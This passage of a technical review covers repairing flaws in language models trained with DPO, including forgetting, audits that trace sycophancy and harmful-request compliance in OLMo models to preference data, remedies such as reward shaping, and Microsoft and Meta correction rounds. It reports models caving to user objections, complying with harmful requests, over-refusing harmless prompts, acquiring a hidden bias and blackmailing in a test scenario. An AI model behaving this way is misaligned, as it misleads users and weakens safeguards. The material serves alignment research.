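| Sort a query into one of five categories | No | −30 points |

The chosen responses kept almost the same probability throughout. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between chosen and rejected responses came from suppressing the rejected ones, whose probability per word fragment fell by a factor of about a million on the compressed model used for training. In all eight runs, performance fell most on sorting queries, which requires a bare label, a very different format from a long analysis. But three tasks are too few to establish that format was the reason, and Yuan did not train a version without the added term. Most of the damage occurred early, while the gap was growing from 1 to 3, and the gap eventually reached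 about 7.

Exact-match scoring also nearly produced a false alarm. Partway through training, the model began to write "1" where the answer key had "Item 1", so its extraction accuracy was scored at 62% when it was actually 99%. Tests for side effects should therefore distinguish a lost skill from a change in format, but a format change can still break software that reads the output.

### Distance from the original model

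Researchers have also studied forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Most of these studies compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, so their results apply to DPO only indirectly.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science questions or tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on the benchmarks. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but supervised fine-tuning substantially weakened the model's old abilities, while reinforcement learning caused almost no loss.

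They then looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi$ on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\,\sim\,\text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

This measure reverses the direction of the RLHF penalty. It averages over the original model's responses, so it is large when the trained model has nearly stopped writing things the original wrote often. In a small image-classifying network, a curve based on this measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2=0.96$), compared with 34–58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the curve accounted for 71%. A developer can compute the measure on the correction prompts alone, without old data.

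Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning by proving that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct samples gives the distribution closest to the model's among all those that are always correct. Suppose the assistant keeps Canberra in 40% of its replies, spread over several wordings. Keeping only those replies preserves the mix of wordings and gives a KL divergence from the original model of $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, measured in the same direction as the RLHF penalty. Training the assistant to always use one correct wording that it now writes 1% of the time also makes it always right, but moves it much further, to a divergence of $\ln(1/0.01)$, or 4.6.

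In the small network, the closest set of perfectly correct labels could be calculated. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the choice of target responses mattered more than the algorithm.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning and asked how fresh the data must be. They trained four Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game, then tested the tasks they had not trained on, including math and safety. Their fine-tuning data came from a larger Llama model. For the two larger models, the gains on the target task and the average losses elsewhere, in percentage points, were:

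| Model and target task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
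| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Fine-tuning on the model's own responses still caused a great deal of forgetting when the researchers sampled only once, from the starting model, and kept the correct responses. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on general knowledge this way, compared with 28.9 with the larger model's responses. When the researchers sampled again at the start of every pass through the data, fine-tuning matched or beat its usual target scores with little or no forgetting. If this carries over to DPO, batch rounds with fresh samples could capture most of the benefit of continuous sampling, but a single large batch could not.

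The two studies disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their runs, so a straight-line fit explains about 27% of the variation. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B's divergence was three times as large after training on the larger model's responses as after training on its own, yet it forgot slightly less. Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence from only 100 examples, which may explain some of the scatter. KL divergence is useful as a warning sign, but a small value doesn't show that a correction stayed local.

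### The learning rate as a rival explanation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) argue that much of the forgetting blamed on off-policy data comes from aggressive training settings. They reran experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Shenfeld's group with a lower learning rate (the size of each weight update) and smaller batches. In a tool-use experiment, scores with the gentler settings were 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on old ones. In the general-knowledge experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, where Chen and colleagues had seen their worst forgetting, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the target task and lost essentially nothing on other tasks.

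Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate too, and found that it reduced forgetting but never reached the same target score, even with five times as many passes. Joshi and colleagues also used smaller batches, which give the model more updates per pass and may explain their better results. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of models that learn from a stronger teacher, supports Joshi and colleagues. It found that on-policy samples had no consistent advantage in reducing forgetting, and that the learning rate mattered most.

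This objection is weaker against *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from a wide range of settings. But on-policy data now looks like one way to keep a correction local rather than a requirement. It may also make the choice of settings less critical. Joshi and colleagues found that an on-policy version of fine-tuning worked across a wider range of settings, although it still caused severe forgetting at some of them. A developer with a forgetting problem should try a few learning rates before paying for new labels, since this requires none.

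### Forgetting under DPO itself

Direct tests of DPO are scarcer. The nearest one, in *RL's Razor*, trained a model with SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference model, on fixed pairs of correct and incorrect science answers from outside sources. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that used only correct samples caused as little forgetting as the full version, so the reduced forgetting came from on-policy sampling rather than from learning from bad examples. Shenfeld and colleagues did not run SimPO on the model's own responses, which would have been the most useful test for correction rounds.

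In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) tested DPO on a much larger scale, with more favorable results. They trained seven models of up to 80 billion parameters on legal or medical data and tracked 52 measures of general ability and behavior. Under matched training conditions, DPO lowered these measures by an average of 2.7% relative to the starting model, compared with 12.7% for supervised fine-tuning on instructions. Applying DPO after fine-tuning partly reversed these declines.

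Some losses were larger than the average. Performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some model families, and refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1% in the Llama models. The averages do not adjust for how much each method taught the model, so DPO may have caused less forgetting partly because it changed the model less. Their pairs came from a fixed dataset of 126,000, so off-policy DPO does not always cause as much forgetting as SimPO did. Neither study resembles a narrow correction with a thousand pairs, for which Yuan's 30-point loss is the more relevant warning.

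Repeated training rounds complicate the measurement. *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (2026) points out that when each round starts from the previous model and also uses it as the reference, that model affects both what the next round learns and how developers measure it. Every implicit reward resets to zero at the start of a round, so the rewards no longer show losses from earlier rounds. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) avoids this by measuring all rounds against the original base model. It also divides the old pairs into four groups by how firmly the model had learned them, which shows whether a small average loss hides a large loss among the pairs it had learned least firmly.

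### How well the usual protections work

Evidence is mixed on whether a stronger KL penalty, the obvious safeguard, protects against forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from reinforcement learning barely changed how much models forgot, except in Llama models trained on instructions. In *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large penalty limited learning on a chat task, and a small one allowed math skills to decline.

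The penalty also acts only where training measures it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on an old task limits the loss on that task, but measuring this divergence requires old prompts or a substitute for them. DPO's $\beta$ affects only the responses in the pairs. To protect poems and SQL queries, a developer could sample responses to prompts that ask for them and add a penalty like HyPO's on those samples, which needs no labels.

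Raising $\beta$ can even make models learn more of an unwanted bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained models with DPO on pairs that carried a hidden bias. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 improved accuracy on held-out pairs but also strengthened the bias. At 0.64, accuracy improved further and the bias weakened. At 0.02 or below, the models became incoherent or barely acquired the bias. In the counseling experiment, by contrast, lowering $\beta$ made the side effect worse, so neither raising nor lowering it is generally safe.

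Replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones, has better support. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) compared it with a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. On math, replaying the model's earlier successful solutions preserved more of what it could already solve and reached higher final scores than either of two penalty strengths. On coding, the stronger penalty preserved most of what the model could already solve, but only by sharply limiting what it learned. For DPO, the mixed chat and math training by Lanchantin and colleagues also suggests that replay helps, and *Thomson* (2026) describes a set of "rehearsal" pairs built to restore math, safety and other abilities that earlier training had weakened.

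Replay is gentler when the reference model is the one from the original training. With that reference, a well-learned old pair with an implicit reward gap of 2 has a training weight of only 0.12. The weight rises toward 0.5 if the correction shrinks the gap, so the pair has a strong effect only when the model starts to forget it. If the developer has refreshed the reference, the same pair starts at a weight of 0.5, and training on it keeps widening a gap that was already wide enough.

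Generic old data protects less well against forgetting. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal training data with a general-purpose mixture, forgetting did not consistently decrease. Some abilities were retained better and others worse.

Small adapters limit how much of the model can change. LoRA, the usual kind, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In *CapTrack*'s tests on supervised fine-tuning, smaller adapters forgot less but also learned less, and averaging the trained model with the original had the same trade-off. Yuan's adapter contained only 0.034% of the model's parameters, yet the score on the sorting task still fell by 30 points. An adapter takes few resources to train and is easy to remove if a round goes badly, but it doesn't confine the correction to the target behavior.

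The most direct evidence for DPO supports filtering out pairs whose two replies are of the same type, though it comes mainly from one experiment on refusals. It's less clear how the similarity results apply to pairs made by small edits, which worked well for the therapist models, because the two replies differ in the target behavior but share most of their words and may have similar internal states. A developer who uses small edits should at least record the probabilities of the chosen replies during training, and stop to look at fresh samples if those probabilities start to fall.

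## Audits that trace flaws back to the preference data

A developer who still has the old preference pairs may be able to fix a flaw without collecting new ones, by finding the pairs that caused it, deleting or relabeling them, and running DPO again. Outsiders can test this on OLMo and Tülu, two families of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute publishes the preference data and the models saved before and after each training stage. The results depend heavily on the flaw. Some flaws come from pairs that a reader would recognize as bad, while others remain even after tens of thousands of pairs are removed.

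### A flaw that came from recognizable pairs

Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied a safety flaw in OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a paper from Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of neural networks. The model refused certain harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but after DPO it often complied with them if they came with an extra instruction unrelated to the harm.

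To find the cause, they ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how much each resembled the change in behavior. Let $a(x,y)$ be the SFT model's average internal activation while it reads the response $y$ to prompt $x$. For 150 prompts that brought out the flaw, they took the activation for the DPO model's harmful response, subtracted the activation for the SFT model's refusal, and averaged the results:

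$$v=\frac{1}{150}\sum_{j=1}^{150}\Big[a\big(x_j,y_j^{\mathrm{DPO}}\big)-a\big(x_j,y_j^{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)\Big]$$

For each training pair, they computed the corresponding difference, $u=a(x,y_w)-a(x,y_l)$, and ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of $u$ and $v$. A high similarity means the chosen response differs from the rejected one in the same way the flawed model's responses differ from the earlier model's. As a check, they added $v$ to the SFT model's activations, and the model began to comply with harmful requests, again only when the extra instruction was present.

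The pairs at the top of the ranking mostly contained harmful or explicit requests, with a chosen response that complied and a rejected one that refused. GPT-4o had graded responses from a pool of 20 models, and the response with the highest grade became the chosen one, so the judge had apparently often graded compliance above refusal. Xiao and Aranguri then changed the data in three ways, retrained from the SFT checkpoint each time, and tested the results on 120 new prompts:

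| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful responses | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | No noticeable loss in math or instruction following, slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of those pairs | 78% | Slight loss in math, slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Drop every pair with a response from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in math |

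The extra refusals may come from pairs at the other end of the ranking. In some of these, the chosen response refused a harmless request, such as one for a sarcastic review of a children's television show. Removing the pairs that favored compliance left less to offset these refusals.

Dropping source models is a less precise repair than the table suggests. If all 20 models wrote equally many responses, about 37% of pairs would include a response from at least one of any four models, so this change probably removed well over 100,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri also tried four ranking methods, each of which picked a different set of four models, and the 84% appears to come from the set that worked best.

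### Relabeling instead of recollecting

Swapping labels works better than deleting pairs because it reverses their push on the model instead of only removing it. The reversal is exact at the start of DPO training, when both implicit rewards are zero. If the top-ranked pairs together push toward the flaw with strength $S$, deleting them reduces that push by $S$, while swapping them reduces it by $2S$. Swapping also doubles the effect of mistakes in the ranking. If 6,000 of the 30,000 pairs were already labeled correctly, deletion would discard them, but swapping would make their labels wrong, which could explain the small loss in math.

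A judge could avoid that by reading the 30,000 pairs and swapping only the mislabeled ones. Xiao and Aranguri did not try this, but they paid $500 in API fees to have GPT-5-mini score every response in the dataset. At that rate, scoring 30,000 pairs would cost about $40. Crowdworkers, at the 8.3 cents per label mentioned earlier, would cost about $2,500. The developer pays nothing for sampling because the responses already exist.

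The ranking took 12 hours on one H100 GPU, or about $30. A gradient-based method took 128 hours, or about $320, and removing the pairs it ranked highest reduced the flaw less. The $30 does not include building $v$. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri started from 8,000 and sampled 100 responses to each from both models, both with and without the extra instruction. They therefore had 3.2 million responses to generate and score. At GPT-5-mini's price per response in the dataset, scoring them would cost about $2,100, although these responses were probably shorter. When they removed only the smallest number of pairs they tried, however, the gradient-based method and the language-model judge both reduced the flaw more than the ranking did.

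### A flaw with no visible source

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tried the same kind of ranking on the flaw from the Canberra example. They asked OLMo 3 7B multiple-choice questions and objected to its correct answers in 11 wordings. The model changed those answers 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO.

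The roughly 260,000 preference pairs don't seem to encourage sycophancy. Only 4% of them are conversations with more than one exchange. The user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, and none of the 11 favors giving in to the user. A language model judged that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's position. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen response only 10.6% of the time. One would therefore expect training on these pairs to make the model less sycophantic.

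Filtering didn't help either. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 of the pairs ranked as most responsible, and the retrained models gave in about as often as before.

The audit traced the flaw instead to the models that had written the responses. In about half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, with no judge comparing them. This recipe, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two models. Qwen3-32B abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers when it met an objection, while Qwen3-0.6B abandoned only 0.6%. Training on this half alone produced an abandonment rate of 38%. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 ranked responses from a pool of 23 models, produced a rate of 21%.

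### How a difference between two models reaches a third

Suppose model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one. Given two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ in random order, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one follows from Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)}=\sigma\!\left(\ln\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\ln\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}\right)$$

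This is the Bradley-Terry formula with $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ as the reward. DPO therefore rewards whatever distinguishes $C$ from $R$, including habits that nobody meant to teach. If the student generalizes this reward to conversations outside the data, the reward for caving in is $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the rates at which the two teachers cave in. For the two Qwen models, $s_C/s_R$ is about 22.5, so the reward would be about 3.1.

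The student gives in 38% of the time, although neither of its teachers does so more than 14% of the time. This happens because the student learns from the ratio of its teachers' rates, which can be large even if both rates are low. When Blank and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, the student gave in only 21% of the time. Six other losses that contrast chosen and rejected responses all produced rates of at least 32%.

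They then generated new responses to the same prompts with other pairs of teachers. Both teachers in each pair came from the same model family. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates ($R^2=0.76$). Six of the results show how strong the pattern is and where it fails. The student's rate before DPO was 12.5%.

| Chosen responses from | Rejected responses from | Teachers' rates | Student's rate |
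|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-0.6B | 13.6% and 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-32B | 0.6% and 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% and 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | OLMo-2-7B | 27.1% and 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-4B | 5.3% and 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-14B | 6.7% and 5.3% | 6.6% |

Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, so the student might just be learning to resemble a larger model. The OLMo-2 results are evidence against this, because the smaller OLMo-2 model gives in more often and choosing its responses raised the student's rate. The results for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B fit the size explanation better. These two models give in about equally often, yet the student's rate nearly doubled when the larger one wrote the chosen responses and nearly halved when the smaller one did. The ratio of the teachers' rates is a good predictor overall, but something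 else that comes with size or ability also seems to matter.

The second row of the table shows the reversed-label test. Swapping every label nearly eliminated the flaw, which is strong evidence that the contrast between the teachers caused it. The swap isn't a usable repair because it also teaches the student to prefer a far weaker model's responses. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 58% to 39%. Part of that drop came from long answers that the test cut off, but only about half of the answers with a readable choice were correct. The reversed model also still gave in 82% of the time when the user named a specific wrong option.

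The original finding, a rise from 12% to 32%, applies only to objections like "Are you sure?", which suggest no alternative. When the user named a wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO left the rate almost unchanged at 96.7%. The test also forced the model to answer with a single letter, so it could not reason before deciding. All the student models had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

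### Why removing 60,000 pairs was not enough

Blank and colleagues also trained students on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs. The rate was 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000, and 31% with 75,000, about the same as the released DPO model's. Even if all 60,000 pairs the filter removed had come from the delta-learning half of the data, the remaining 65,000 would have been enough for a rate of about 30%. Filtering therefore can't do much when students learn the flaw from any large enough sample of the data.

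This pattern extends beyond DPO. Rosser and Lee ran a small version of OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning on 25,000 examples and tried to filter out seven behaviors, including heavy use of bold type, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with several methods, including a language-model judge and classifiers trained on the model's activations, then removed the top 10% or 25%. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10% of the data did not make the model use them less often.

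Refusal was the clear exception. Filtering reduced it, and a model trained only on coding examples showed the other behaviors but not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of the behaviors as part of a general assistant character, which almost any assistant data brings out. Refusal seems to depend more on particular examples. This fits the success of Xiao and Aranguri's filter, which also targeted a change in refusals.

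The same methods worked much better on a flaw that Rosser and Lee had planted. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a model trained on the mix gave broadly harmful answers 18.7% of the time. Removing the 6,000 examples that the language-model judge ranked highest lowered the rate to zero, while random removal lowered it to 13.9%. Success on planted flaws is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on a flaw that arose on its own.

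Replacing responses can remove a flaw that persists when they are deleted. Google DeepMind's interpretability team trained a base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data, with responses from a larger Gemini model. The trained model picked up the larger model's habit of doubting that the year was 2026. For 734 of the prompts, either the Gemini response or OLMo's original response mentioned a date. When the researchers used OLMo's responses for those prompts, the habit disappeared. When they dropped the prompts instead, almost nothing changed. They saw the same contrast for blackmail in an artificial test scenario, using 540 prompts that involved role-play.

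A likely reason is that deletion leaves the model with no example of how to respond to those prompts, so its behavior there depends on the remaining data, while new responses provide an example. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the team published it as an informal update, but it supports collecting new responses to the affected prompts over deleting the old ones.

### What the teacher gap means for new pairs

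The lesson from OLMo 3 for a correction round is that the source of both responses matters, even if every label is right. Blank and colleagues recommend using chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic, and suggest that a judge could select them from a large pool of models.

The evidence that a pool helps is encouraging but mixed. Tülu 3's preference data came from such a pool, and its DPO stage lowered the rate of caving in from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27%. This may also partly explain why Yao and colleagues found that DPO lowered the rate in one model family and raised it in another. But the pooled half of OLMo 3's data still raised the rate to 21%, and OLMo 2, where Yao and colleagues saw an increase, also used a pool. A judge that rewards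 quality will tend to choose responses from the more capable models, so some of the capability gap between the sources of chosen and rejected responses remains.

Using teachers that give in equally often may not keep the student's rate from rising either. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B already gave in at similar rates. A straight line fitted to all the published teacher pairs predicts that a student with equally matched teachers would give in about 16% of the time, still slightly above its starting rate.

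This gap would vanish if the same model wrote both responses in every pair. In the formula above, $p_C$ and $p_R$ would be equal, so the reward $\ln(p_C/p_R)$ would be zero for every response, leaving only the judge's preferences to learn from. Blank and colleagues did not test this inference from the formula. If it holds, on-policy pairs have an advantage separate from the win rates compared earlier. However, the developer would again need a judge to say which response is better, and delta learning is attractive because it avoids that need.

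Training on pairs in which both responses come from the same model would stop adding the teachers' habits to the student, but it would not undo a habit the student already has. Undoing a habit requires pairs whose two responses differ in the flawed behavior, as in the targeted training on objections.

Developers often build correction pairs by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from the model being trained. This reintroduces the gap, because DPO then rewards everything that distinguishes the stronger model. Before using such pairs, a developer can test both models for the flaw and closely related ones. For the Canberra flaw, this takes a few thousand conversations per model and no human labels.

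### Predicting a flaw before training

Both audits so far started from a flaw that somebody had already noticed. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), who also work at Goodfire, instead tried to predict, before running DPO, what a set of preference pairs would teach the model.

Bhalla and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable concept, such as religious scripture or a polite refusal. They grouped related features and measured, for different parts of the dataset, which groups were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They predicted that training would strengthen those groups.

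The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with Dolci, the preference data behind OLMo 3. For features grouped by the content of the responses, the predictions closely matched the changes that DPO produced ($R^2=0.9$). The match was looser ($R^2=0.58$) for behaviors tied to particular kinds of prompt, which often made up only about 0.1% of the data. Both results were measured on prompts from Dolci, so they are little evidence of how well the predictions would match on prompts unlike those in the training data.

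The method flagged preference pairs that favored complying with unsafe requests, and safety tests confirmed that DPO had made the model refuse fewer such requests. It also found four narrow flaws that few developers would think to test for: flattering users who ask pseudo-profound physics questions, writing a questionable kind of fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links when users ask for help with sensitive topics.

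The audit by Bhalla and colleagues did not reveal the flaw that Blank and colleagues found in the same data. Bhalla and colleagues ran three published sets of sycophancy tests and saw only a slight change after DPO, although the rate of giving in to objections had more than doubled in OLMo 3. The results don't contradict each other, because the two groups trained different models and used different tests. But a developer can't take an audit that finds little as proof that the data are harmless.

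### Removing what the audit found

To weaken a flaw during training, Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies, including filtering and what they call reward shaping. In reward shaping, a detector gives each response a score $s(x,y)$ for the unwanted concept, and training uses the corrected reward

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

If the chosen response was preferred partly because it contains the concept, the correction removes that part of its advantage. A large $\lambda$ can push the model in the opposite direction, which filtering can't do. Across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only remedy that fairly consistently restored refusals of unsafe requests without adding many refusals of harmless ones.

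To correct style, the researchers targeted one of five formatting habits at a time: bold type, emoji, tables, horizontal lines or long dashes. Most corrections also reduced the other four, because the detectors had learned to recognize heavy formatting in general. Detectors built from sparse autoencoder features affected the other habits less, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. This side effect hardly matters to a developer who dislikes all five habits, but it shows how difficult it is to isolate one behavior among several that usually occur together.

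The four narrow flaws were harder to fix. Even with the best remedy for each, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable drop, and they were not eliminated. The model kept producing fan fiction after the researchers filtered out the matching preference pairs. They then found far more similar examples in the supervised fine-tuning data, so DPO was probably amplifying something the model had already learned.

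Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. It offers Silico, a platform for inspecting and changing training data, and its post *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) uses the study to invite customers to sign up. Even so, Goodfire acknowledges that two narrow flaws, the invented links and the physics flattery, were only partly fixed, and it proposes rewriting the data or generating new examples.

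Independent evidence supports the company's findings on refusals, where Rosser and Lee's filter also worked. The evidence is less favorable on sycophancy, where Blank and colleagues at Stanford and Columbia found that the ranking method did not help.

### Keeping the pairs and changing the training

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), another Goodfire team, returned to OLMo 3's sycophancy and confirmed that the preference pairs look harmless. A language-model judge classified fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and more of the sycophantic responses were rejected than chosen. Filtering out 30,000 pairs with an improved detector lowered the sycophancy rate only slightly.

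They got much further by leaving the pairs alone and adding a penalty to the DPO loss. Let $z$ be the model's activation at one layer, $v$ the direction in which activations shift when a reply is sycophantic, and $m(z)$ the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. The penalty is

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\langle\nabla m(z),v\rangle\,\langle z,v\rangle\big)^2\Big]$$

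The factor $\langle z,v\rangle$ measures how much sycophancy the activation contains, and $\langle\nabla m(z),v\rangle$ measures how strongly the reward gap responds to it. Their product estimates how much of the gap depends on sycophancy. The model can still learn to prefer the chosen responses, but training penalizes it for using sycophancy to distinguish them from the rejected ones.

With this penalty, OLMo 3 7B kept nearly all of its benchmark gains from DPO while its sycophancy stayed at the level before DPO. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Filtering and reward shaping did no better than a lower learning rate, which reduces sycophancy only by making the model learn less of everything. The results with the penalty suggest that preference learning need not increase sycophancy, contrary to Blank and colleagues' conclusion that sycophancy is a feature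 of preference learning itself.

This approach requires the developer to know about the flaw in advance, find a direction that represents it, and repeat DPO from the SFT checkpoint. The sycophancy test can't detect whether models have become less willing to accept valid corrections, a side effect that Ma and colleagues found on some question sets.

### Choosing between repair and recollection

The easiest check is to measure the flaw before and after DPO. If the SFT model already shows the flaw at nearly the same rate as the DPO model, as OLMo 3's SFT model did when users named a wrong answer, the old preference pairs are not the main cause. Repairing those pairs will not remove the flaw, so the developer needs new pairs that train against it.

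If DPO introduced the flaw, it makes sense to rank the old pairs and read the top hundred or so. If many of them clearly reward the flawed behavior, having a judge relabel the top-ranked pairs costs less than collecting a similar number of new ones. If they look ordinary, deleting them will probably achieve little, and the developer should check which models wrote the chosen and rejected responses. The remedy is then to replace the responses in much of the dataset or change the loss.

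The need to retrain can favor collecting new pairs over repairing the old data. After a repair, the developer has to rerun DPO on the whole dataset and then repeat every correction made since the original run. With a thousand targeted new pairs, the developer can instead train the current model further. For a single narrow flaw in a large model, this may be cheaper even if the developer knows exactly which old pairs caused the flaw.

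Some repairs also depend on records that developers don't always keep. Blank and colleagues could not calculate the average sycophancy of the teachers behind Tülu 3's original pairs, because the dataset does not specify which model wrote each response. Recording the model behind each response in new pairs takes almost no effort and lets a developer check for a teacher gap later.

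## What developers report from repeated correction rounds

Companies that release language models usually correct many flaws in one round and describe the work in a technical report. These reports cover flaws found in real models, at a scale few academic experiments reach. They seldom show whether a particular set of preference pairs fixed a particular flaw, because the company was trying to finish a model and changed several things at once.

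### Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle

Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, describe how Microsoft made its small Phi-3 models safer over several rounds. Each round had five stages:

1. The training team assembled safety data from public datasets and wrote new examples based on testers' findings.
2. It mixed these with ordinary preference data and trained the model with supervised fine-tuning and DPO.
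3. It scored several versions on safety and quality benchmarks and shortlisted the best.
4. An independent red team, whose job is to provoke harmful output, tested the shortlisted versions.
5. The benchmark results and the red team's findings showed which weaknesses to work on next.

When the red team reported a specific risk, the training team built a dataset for it, using either fine-tuning examples or preference pairs, depending on which worked better. The paper gives no counts for either.

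After several rounds, harmful responses to the red team's prompts had fallen by 75% on average. That figure compares models with and without safety training, so it includes the effect of the public datasets as well as the fixes. The same red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so the models may do worse on other testers' prompts. Haider and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds reduce many more risks than a single fine-tuning job typically can. This is plausible, but they did not report results from a single fine-tuning job on all the data they had by the end. Those results would show whether repeating the training helped, or only the data added in response to the red team's findings.

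They also measured how often models refused 200 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful:

| Model | Refused harmful prompts | Refused harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.5% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 81.5% | 2.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.0% | 0.8% |

Models that refused more harmful prompts generally refused more harmless ones too, which Haider and colleagues describe as a well-known trade-off. But Llama 3 refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and only 6 harmless ones, compared with Phi-3-medium's 31. Developers therefore needn't assume that a rise in harmless refusals after a safety round is unavoidable. The Phi-3 figures cover only the final models, so they don't show whether harmless refusals grew from round to round.

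### Six rounds at Meta

Meta's earlier model, Llama 2, used RLHF, and its developers collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the share of pairs that annotators rated nearly equal rose sharply as the models improved. Later labels therefore took as much work as earlier ones but often carried less information.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta switched to DPO for Llama 3 and ran six rounds. In each round, annotators talked to several recent models and compared responses from two of them at a time. They chose the better response and rated how strongly they preferred it on a four-level scale from "marginally better" to "significantly better". Meta trained only on pairs from the top two levels. Annotators could also improve the better response by rewriting it or giving the model feedback, so some prompts had three ranked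 responses, with the edited one first. Editing also let annotators supply the right answer when both models got it wrong.

Meta ran DPO mainly on the latest batches of preference pairs, so that the pairs resembled what the current model would write. It also trained a reward model on the preference data from all rounds and used it to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled responses to each prompt for the supervised fine-tuning data. Each round seems to have started again from the pretrained model. If so, old comparisons influenced the new model mostly through those selected responses, while DPO was used mainly to correct recent problems.

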